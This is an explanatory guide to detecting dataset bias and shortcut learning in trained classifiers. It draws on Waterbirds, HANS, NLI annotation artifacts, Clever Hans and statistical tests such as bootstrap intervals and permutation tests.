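# How to test whether a trained model relies on dataset bias, and what to do when it does

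## What is dataset bias, and when does a model rely on it?

A classifier is a model that learns to label inputs from examples people have already labelled, such as photographs marked with the kind of bird they show, or pairs of sentences marked with how they relate. The people who gather the examples want the model to learn the task, but the examples nearly always contain other patterns too. If most photographs of ducks contain water, water predicts the label "duck" nearly as well as the duck does, so a model that used only the water would still get most of the photographs right.

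A *dataset bias* is a pattern like this one, which predicts the label but is not part of what the model is meant to learn. The *cue* is the concrete feature that carries the bias, here the water. In text, it may be a single word or the length of an answer. A model shows *reliance* on a cue when its answers depend on it, meaning that they change or fail when the cue changes but the right answer stays the same. The decision rule behind those answers ("water, therefore duck") is a *shortcut*, which works on data that resemble the training set and fails on other data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list other names for this problem, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, and complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community.

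Whether a pattern is a bias depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the data alone. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. They also distinguish patterns that exist in the world before anyone collects a dataset, such as ducks spending their time on water, from patterns that come from the collecting, such as a photographer's signature on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. A model can learn either kind. The signature should stop predicting the class once pictures come from another source, whereas the water will still predict it most of the time and fail on the exceptions.

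### Sentence pairs and pasted birds

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions of photographs they could not see and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

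Photo captions are short and concrete, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the exercise with ten genres of written and spoken English, from telephone conversations to government reports. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 training pairs from only five of the genres. A "matched" test set covers the same five genres and a "mismatched" one covers the other five, so researchers can test how a model performs on unfamiliar kinds of text. But workers wrote the hypothesis sentences to much the same instructions in all ten genres, so any habit of theirs could appear in both test sets.

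One such habit was to use a negation when asked to write a false sentence. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports counts for a training split of 206,175 MNLI pairs. A negation word appears in 14,671 of the hypotheses, and 76% of those pairs are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. So negation is a strong cue where it occurs, but it occurs in only 7% of the pairs. Both corpora have stayed in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

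The bird example is artificial on purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the *Waterbirds* dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either ocean or lake for water, or bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl have the label "waterbird"; all other species have the label "landbird". In the training set about 95% of each kind appear on the background one would expect and 5% on the other. Label and background together define four groups, with these training counts from LaBonte and colleagues:

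| Bird | Background | Cue and label | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | agree | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | conflict | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | conflict | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | agree | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The images in the two large groups are *bias-aligned*, meaning that the cue points to the right label. The other 240 are *bias-conflicting*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups. MNLI has six groups, since each of its three labels can occur with or without a negation word, and worst-group accuracy is defined the same way there.

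Because Sagawa and colleagues chose which background to paste each bird onto, they could make a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network then in common use, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it approximates the score on a test set with the same skew. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the dataset's labels are wrong, but a few wrong labels are unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points.

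### Two models with the same score

A good average can hide a gap like that. In a made-up test set of 1,000 items, the cue agrees with the label in 900 and conflicts with it in 100. Model A gets all 900 aligned items right but only 20 of the conflicting ones. Model B gets 828 of the aligned items and 92 of the conflicting ones right. Both models get 920 items right, so both score 92%. But A's accuracy falls from 100% on aligned items to 20% on conflicting ones, while B's is 92% on both.

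If *a* is accuracy on aligned items, *c* is accuracy on conflicting items and *p* is the share of aligned items, the test score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. When *p* is 0.9, a one-point gain in *a* offsets a nine-point loss in *c*. Models A and B therefore get the same score, although A is 8 points better on aligned items and 72 points worse on conflicting ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, A would score 60% and B would still score 92%. If only a tenth of the items were aligned, A would score 28%.

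Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test data. Both parts then have roughly the same *p*, so developers cannot tell A from B by the ordinary test score. Delzer and Bender add that the validation data, on which developers compare candidate models and choose settings, often have the same skew. A developer may therefore pick a model because it has the shortcut. They cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A test set from the same hospitals would have had the same markers.

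### Why ordinary training gives little reason to avoid the cue

*Ordinary training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to reduce its average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Every example counts equally, and the loss does not depend on which part of the input led to the answer. On the Waterbirds training set, a model can classify 4,555 of 4,795 images (95%) correctly from the background alone, by labelling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird.

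The 240 conflicting images still add to the loss, which in principle pushes the model towards using the bird, but a large network can memorise them instead. The ResNet50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so almost no loss remained to push it further. On new images, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The researchers also tried a heavy penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Ordinary training then sacrificed accuracy on the small groups. Average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

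It is less clear why models learn the background before the bird. Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations, including that the cue is often simpler or less noisy than the relevant feature, and so easier to fit. But they also cite work in which models took the shortcut when it was not inherently easier to learn. The order of events in training may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) hypothesizes that a cue that reliably predicts the label early in training is more likely to become part of the model's decision rule, whereas a cue that is visible but unreliable at that stage may have less influence later.

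### A cue in the data is not yet reliance

People often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that the data contain a cue, that a model could use it, and that this particular model does use it.

Counting can show whether the data contain a cue, as with the negation words in MNLI. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which deals with robot-control models that take instructions in language, writes the condition as *I*(*T*; *Z*) > 0 in the training data, without reference to any model. *T* is the task in the instruction, *Z* is an irrelevant visual cue, and *I* is their mutual information, which is above zero when knowing one helps to predict the other.

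A model can use the cue only if the cue is present in its input and a model of that type can learn its link to the label. This can be checked by training a model on the cue alone or on a part of the input that contains it. Success does not show whether a model trained on the whole input uses the cue. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, treats such a success as a reason to scrutinise the benchmark, not the model. Similarly, a model that could use the relevant feature may not do so. LaBonte and colleagues describe the hypothesis that ordinarily trained networks do learn features of the bird, but get waterbirds on land wrong because their last layer gives the background too much weight.

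Whether a model *does* use the cue is a question about its behaviour, so the evidence has to come from inputs where the answer the cue suggests and the right answer differ. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it suggests, and compares how often the model predicts the suggested label on these examples and on examples without the cue. The comparison is needed because a model makes mistakes for many reasons, and only an excess of mistakes in the direction of the cue is evidence that it relies on the cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* applies a similar standard to its robots, and separately records how often a robot attempts the task that goes with the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

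A cue can be present in the training data and go largely unused. In an experiment with planted background sounds, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) counted a shortcut as learned only if removing the background significantly lowered the classifier's recall, the share of true instances it finds. Applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquid with female speech met that standard. Dog sounds with a clock, another planted pair, did not meet it.

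Models can also differ in how strongly they rely on a bias. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. The researchers put a patch on some of the dog images in the training set, then put the same patch on test images of ships. As the share of patched dogs in training rose, the model did worse on both patched ships and dogs without the patch.

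### Bias and unfairness

Dataset bias is a statistical notion and need not involve people, as when most photos of ducks have a lake in the background. It overlaps with the everyday meaning of bias, treating some people unfairly, when the cue marks a social group. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label. Gender predicts the label in this dataset, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Their model, trained in the ordinary way, had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

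CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled "toxic" or "neutral", is a plainer case of possible harm. LaBonte and colleagues found that 16% of the training comments that mention an identity such as Muslim, black or LGBT are toxic, against 8% of the others. A model that treated the mention itself as a sign of toxicity would flag harmless comments about these groups too often, which would be both a shortcut and unfair. A model can also be unfair without using a shortcut. If the labelers were prejudiced, a model that reproduces their labels faithfully will be unfair even though it scores well in every group.

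### Clever Hans

A good way to test for reliance is to identify the suspected signal, block it, and see whether performance drops. This approach is older than machine learning. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. *Clever Hans*, a 1907 report by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes how he found out what the horse was doing.

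Pfungst began by showing Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card. So Hans needed somebody who knew the answer, but the test did not show what signal he was using. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear a question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly, and his experiments with ear-muffs seemed to prove it. But when Pfungst repeated them, he kept getting correct answers when Hans supposedly could not hear.

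He then tested whether Hans relied on sight. Hans wore large blinders throughout, and got 2 of 35 answers right (6%) when the questioner was out of view, but 89% of 56 when the questioner stepped forward into view. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the failures. Any test that blocks a cue needs a control like this one, because the method of blocking may itself impair performance.

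An earlier attempt with smaller blinders did not reliably block Hans's view. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and 72% of the answers in those trials were right. Hans got only 24% right in the 25 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner. Combining the doubtful trials with those 25, as von Osten had done, gives a success rate of about 53%, which would have suggested that the horse could answer without seeing anyone.

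Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. The questioner bent forward slightly after asking the question, then jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. A picture of a waterbird on a forest background tests an image classifier in the same way, because the background suggests one answer and the bird another, and the tester can see which one the model gives.

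## How is a suspected bias turned into a test?

Pfungst suspected that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's head moved, so he kept still past the right answer and watched whether the horse went on. Tests of trained models follow the same plan. The tester names a cue beforehand and collects inputs on which the cue and the task call for different answers. This is a *targeted test*, and until the results are in, the tester's idea about the cue is only a *suspicion*. The procedure has six steps:

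1. State the suspicion precisely enough that anyone could work out which answer the shortcut gives for a particular input.
2. Work out where that answer differs from a competent model's answer.
3. Find or build enough examples of that kind, plus similar ones on which the shortcut happens to be right.
4. Add controls, so that a model can't pass or fail for some unrelated reason.
5. Give the examples to people, to check that the labels are right and that the task is feasible.
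6. Measure accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting examples.

Getting the examples usually takes the most work. A tester can either write new ones or sort the ones already in a test set. Writing new ones produces a *challenge set*, a test set that any model using the suspected shortcut must fail.

### Three suspected shortcuts

A well-known challenge set for sentence pairs is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to test models trained on MNLI. They suspected that such models answer "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. They divided this suspicion into three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

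- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", since the actor may not have danced.
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which leaves open whether the artist slept.

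Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence also has full lexical overlap, so the three rules are nested. The counts in the MNLI training set are nested too:

| Shortcut | Pairs it gets right | Pairs it gets wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model that answers "entailment" whenever there is full overlap is therefore right in 89% of those cases, and only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the rule. Even these may do little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use word overlap everywhere else.

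### What the suspicion predicts

A model that uses one of these shortcuts answers "entailment" on every pair where the shortcut applies, while a competent model does so only when the premise entails the hypothesis. Both models are right on the pairs where it does, so accuracy on those pairs doesn't distinguish them.

On the other pairs, a model that always follows the shortcut should score 0%. This prediction is more specific than "the model will do worse". A model that couldn't interpret the sentences and guessed would get about 50% right, so a score far below 50% means that something is systematically leading the model to the wrong answer.

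HANS still needs the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "non-entailment".

### Templates and controls

MNLI itself has too few conflicting pairs for a test. Researchers usually evaluate on its matched development set of 9,815 pairs. If full-overlap exceptions are as rare there as in the training set, the development set has six or seven of them.

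McCoy and colleagues therefore generated their own pairs from templates. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. In one template, the premise has the form "The *noun* *preposition* the *noun* *verb*", and the hypothesis is made of the second noun and the verb. It yields "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". They also made sure that no lexical overlap pair was also a subsequence pair and that no subsequence pair was also a constituent pair.

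Templates let them control the vocabulary, which they used to rule out two other explanations of a model's score. One is that the model passes by judging which sentences are plausible. If the premise is "The student read the book", a model can reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without using the grammar. They therefore chose nouns that made plausible subjects and objects for the verbs.

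As the other control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if "believed" only ever took a person as its object in the training data. This control makes unfamiliar verbs a less likely explanation when a model fails.

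It is often debatable whether a HANS pair is neutral or a contradiction, so "Right for the Wrong Reasons" counted both answers as "non-entailment". Merging the two labels before training gave similar results.

### How the models did

They tested four models, which take in a sentence in different ways. The last three columns give accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut is wrong:

| Model | How it represents a sentence | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
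|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Words without their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | Words in order | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | A grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Attention between words, after pretraining on a large body of text | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the half of HANS where the correct answer is entailment, which is also what the shortcuts predict. BERT scored about 97% on that half and about 12% on the other. Its accuracy over the whole dataset is about 55%, which looks like guessing, but guessing would not produce such a gap between the halves.

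BERT also did much better on some constructions than on others. It got 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A tester with several templates should therefore report results for each one.

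McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had adopted the shortcuts. That cautious wording is about right. The hypothesis reuses the premise's words in every HANS pair, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, stilted sentence pair, regardless of overlap, would get much the same results. To rule this out, a tester has to add similar pairs without the overlap or edit the overlap out of individual pairs.

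### Can people do it?

A model's low score means little if the examples are mislabelled or nobody can solve them. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to crowd workers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists who had not heard of the project, who got 97%. The linguists' score suggests that the labels are sound. HANS does seem harder than MNLI, on which crowd workers got 92% right in another study.

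The workers got 75% right where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it was not, so word overlap wasn't what made the sentences hard for them. Their 76% average is probably somewhat too high, though, because the researchers discarded everyone who missed even one of ten easy control questions, which left 95 people out of 200. Five of the controls were simple negations, so the filter also removed anybody who answered "entailment" to everything.

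### The same model, trained 100 times

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. They changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts are wrong, they differed a great deal:

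| Pairs where the shortcut is wrong | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 points |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 point |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

Every run failed on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers"), so that failure is a property of this way of training BERT. The 0% on swaps was partly bad luck, since it is the lowest score in the table and another run of the same code reached 66%.

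This matters most when comparing two training methods. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a remedy that seems to lift the lexical overlap score from 28% to 45% may have had no effect. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 5 points. The variation was still large in 2026, when *UNMASK* reported 9.5% ± 9.8 for ordinarily trained BERT on misleading lexical overlap pairs.

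McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives this some support. It reports that the models that do relatively well on lexical overlap and the models that fail badly lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which are regions of low training loss separated by higher loss. The first group uses sentence structure to some extent, while the second treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words.

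The number of training runs needed depends on the question. A claim about a dataset or a training method needs several. Someone about to deploy a particular model has to test that model, since the average result across other models trained the same way is weak evidence about it.

### Newer language models on HANS

Language models can now do the task without fine-tuning on MNLI, and they score higher on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o on HANS with a short instruction and no examples, and it got 82% right. They cite a score of 75% for ChatGPT-3.5. Their own BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged 52% over ten runs and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs.

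GPT-4o's reported score of 82% on HANS is not split by correct answer. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so the model could have scored 82% on both halves, or 100% on one and 64% on the other. Only the second result would point to a shortcut.

Another result from Min and colleagues shows how an overall score can mislead. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning, written out as text, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They attribute the gain to the graphs exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "no" more often (1,759 more times on HANS). That raises the score on a test where the main error is wrongly answering "yes", even though the model isn't reasoning better.

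GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. A high score from a recent model would also be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the training data. Models that McCoy and colleagues retrained on HANS-like examples mostly did very well on HANS.

### Sorting the test data you already have

Building a challenge set takes time and some expertise, and Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) warn in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* that a new test set very likely has biases its makers haven't noticed. It is easier to sort an existing test set by the suspected cue and compare a model's accuracy on the resulting groups.

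That only works if the test set has enough examples that conflict with the bias. MNLI has too few for word overlap but enough for negation. Going by the counts in the previous section, a development set of 9,815 pairs should contain about 170 hypotheses that have a negation word but are not contradictions.

The basic measure is the *accuracy gap*, which is accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting ones. The two made-up models both scored 92% on 1,000 examples. Model A got all 900 aligned examples right and 20 of the 100 conflicting ones, so its gap is 80 points. Model B got 92% on both groups, so its gap is zero.

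These gaps are estimates, and they are uncertain mainly because there are few conflicting items. A *bootstrap interval* shows how much an estimate could vary. The tester draws 100 items at random from the 100 conflicting ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and computes the accuracy on that sample. The tester repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For model A's accuracy on conflicting items, the interval is about 12% to 28%. Every sample of aligned items scores 100%, so the interval for A's gap is roughly 72 to 88 points. Resampling both groups for model B gives an interval for its gap of about −6 to 6 points, which is compatible with no reliance on the bias.

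Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, use a cautious version of this for models that answer questions about a passage. They draw 800 examples from each group, repeat this 100 times, and count only the distance between the two groups' intervals. By that rule, A's gap would count as 72 points and B's as zero. When a cue varies by degree, such as answer length, they search for the cut-off that gives the widest gap. Some of that gap will be due to chance, so a tester who does this should confirm the result on fresh data.

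### When the conflicting examples are just harder

An accuracy gap can arise just because the conflicting examples are harder for everyone. To check this, Mikula and colleagues measured the same gaps for people. SQuAD, the dataset they used, has answers from three annotators for each question in its validation set, so they could score the annotators against each other.

When the questions were split by answer length, BERT had a gap of 12.5 points and humans had a gap of 13.6, so this result gives no reason to think BERT relied on answer length. When the questions were split by how far the answer was from the question's words in the passage, BERT's gap was 8.6 points and the human gap was 0.3, so natural difficulty explains almost none of BERT's gap.

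They warn that a model can reduce a gap by getting worse on the easier group, so they always report accuracy on the harder group as well.

The choice of groups to compare also matters. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, compare test items that contain a word with all the items that don't. On MNLI, accuracy was higher on items containing "never" by 29 points for FastText, a simple word-based classifier, and by 10 points for BERT. For "no", the gaps were 19 points and 1 point. Huang and Zhu take a positive gap as a sign that the model exploits the word, but sentences with "never" may be easier to classify for other reasons. Comparing only items that contain the word, those with its usual label against those with another, removes that particular doubt.

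Huang and Zhu have a second check that partly addresses this. They duplicate items with the rarer labels until every label is equally common among the items that contain the word. If the model still predicts the word's usual label more often than the others, it is probably using the word.

### A permutation test

Serrano and colleagues compare the two groups within the items that contain a cue. Their null hypothesis is that the cue makes no difference, so the model's errors fall at random across both groups. The *p*-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, that the aligned group would have at least as many correct answers as it does. Because the size of each group and the total number of errors stay fixed, counting gives this probability exactly.

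Model A made 80 errors on 1,000 items, all of them among the 100 conflicting ones. There are C(1000, 80) ways of choosing which 80 items to get wrong, and C(100, 80) of them lie entirely within the conflicting group. No outcome could be more lopsided, so

*p* = C(100, 80) / C(1000, 80) ≈ 10⁻⁹⁹.

Model B also made 80 errors, 72 on aligned items and 8 on conflicting ones. Since a tenth of the items are conflicting, 8 is the number expected by chance (*p* = 0.56).

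A *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence, which depends on both the size of the gap and the size of the test set. Suppose the test set had only 50 items, and model A got all 45 aligned items and 1 of the 5 conflicting items right. The gap would still be 80 points, but *p* would be C(5, 4) / C(50, 4), or about 0.00002, so a tester should report both the gap and the *p*-value.

Serrano and colleagues applied the test to many words at once. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. They pooled the test items that contain any of these words and ran a single test, because separate tests for more than a hundred words would produce some small *p*-values by chance. An item can be in both groups if it contains two cue words that usually go with different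 labels.

They trained three RoBERTa-large models, successors to BERT, on each of three datasets. For SNLI and a set of question pairs from the website Quora, *p* was never above 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the evidence of bias stayed very strong even after they reweighted the training data. For QNLI, the *p*-values were 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, so two training runs fell below the customary 0.05 threshold and one fell above it, despite using the same data and recipe.

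The permutation test does not control for difficulty, because it treats every item as equally likely to be misclassified. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some examples with unusual labels are of poor quality. They give the example of SNLI hypotheses containing the word "favorite", which should mostly be neutral because a photo caption rarely reveals a person's favorite thing. Some of the exceptions may therefore be labelling mistakes. If a large share of the conflicting examples were mislabelled, even a model that ignored the cue would get a tiny *p*-value. Scoring people on the same two groups is also a good safeguard here.

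### Matching

When several suspected cues are correlated with each other, as in hospital data, a tester can select test cases so that none of the cues predicts the label. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using a network they had trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays. The network did moderately well on an ordinary test set, but only about as well as chance when patients with and without a fracture were matched on personal traits and on hospital variables, such as the scanner.

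Matching requires a record of every suspected variable, and it shrinks the test set by discarding patients who have no match. It also tests the matched variables as a group. If accuracy drops after matching on both the scanner and the patient's age, the tester still does not know which of the two the network was using.

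## What does it show when a model can answer from part of the input?

The tests described so far start from a suspicion about a particular cue, such as word overlap. A *partial-input test* can be used when the tester suspects only that some part of the input gives away the answer by itself. The tester removes the rest of the input and measures how many examples a model still gets right. In NLI, the usual test removes the premise. "The woman is asleep" could be an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, depending on the premise, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label.

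### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on SNLI and MNLI. They trained fastText, a classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypothesis sentences and their labels. Then they tested it on new hypotheses, again without premises:

| Test set | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
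|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The model scores only 1.6 points lower on MNLI's unfamiliar genres than on the familiar ones, so most of the cues probably come from the crowd workers' habits rather than from the topics.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues independently found much the same thing in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model, a small neural network, reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two whose hypotheses crowd workers had written. But automatic construction doesn't prevent the problem. On SPR, a dataset generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, while the best published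 model given both sentences had reached 80.6%.

### Where the cues come from

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers used a few shortcuts to write each kind of sentence. To write something definitely true of a caption, a worker could replace a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. To write something that might be true, a worker could add a detail or a reason, which is probably why "tall", "sad" and "because" predict the neutral label. Besides negation, the signs of contradiction included "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

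SNLI's instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment. That may have encouraged some of this, since "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with the entailment label.

Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments.

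No single word explains fastText's score. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, none occurs in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. The classifier adds up many weak cues, so removing every negation from MNLI would probably leave most of those cues in place.

Developers now often use language models to write training data, which can make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the same instructions SNLI's workers had received. They trained a BERT classifier on each model's hypotheses alone. The classifiers correctly labeled 96% of GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral 7B's. A BERT classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses got 72%.

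The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 93% for SNLI. But GPT-4's sentences were very repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Some of the giveaway words came from the examples in the prompt, much as "animals outdoors" seems to have influenced the human workers. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other human-written ones (72%), so GPT-4 apparently exaggerated habits that people already had.

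### Easy and hard examples

A hypothesis-only classifier can also be used to sort the test set. Gururangan and colleagues labelled an example *easy* if fastText got it right without the premise and *hard* if it didn't. They then scored three NLI models trained on full sentence pairs on each group. The best of these, DIIN, got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI it got 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

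"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that NLI models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, and that researchers had overestimated progress on NLI. Its results are weaker evidence of reliance than this suggests. Easy examples account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on SNLI, but they also make up 67% of the test set. A model that used only the cues fastText had found would get every hard example wrong. DIIN got 72.7% of them right, so it must also have used the premise, or cues in the hypothesis that fastText missed.

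As with other accuracy gaps, some of the difference is probably ordinary difficulty, which scores from people on the two groups would reveal.

The hard group also contains cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you remove every contradiction containing "no", the word is left mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Filtering the easy examples out of the training data can therefore create new cues.

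### When the test finds nothing

A dataset can still contain bias when a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with constructed data in which the label is trivial to work out from both sentences together but impossible to work out from either one alone.

In their example, every premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and every hypothesis contains one of B, D and F. The combination determines the label:

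| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. Suppose the data consist only of these nine combinations, in equal numbers. A hypothesis containing B is then equally likely to have any of the three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't beat 33%. A premise-only classifier can't either. But a model that sees both sentences can memorise the table and score 100% without understanding anything.

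The same point can be put in terms of mutual information. If *Y* is the label, *P* the code word in the premise and *H* the code word in the hypothesis, then

*I*(*Y*; *P*) = *I*(*Y*; *H*) = 0, but *I*(*Y*; *P*, *H*) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Three equally common labels carry 1.58 bits in total, so the pair of code words determines the label completely.

Real datasets also have cues that a model can detect only by comparing both sentences. One is word overlap, which HANS tests for. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

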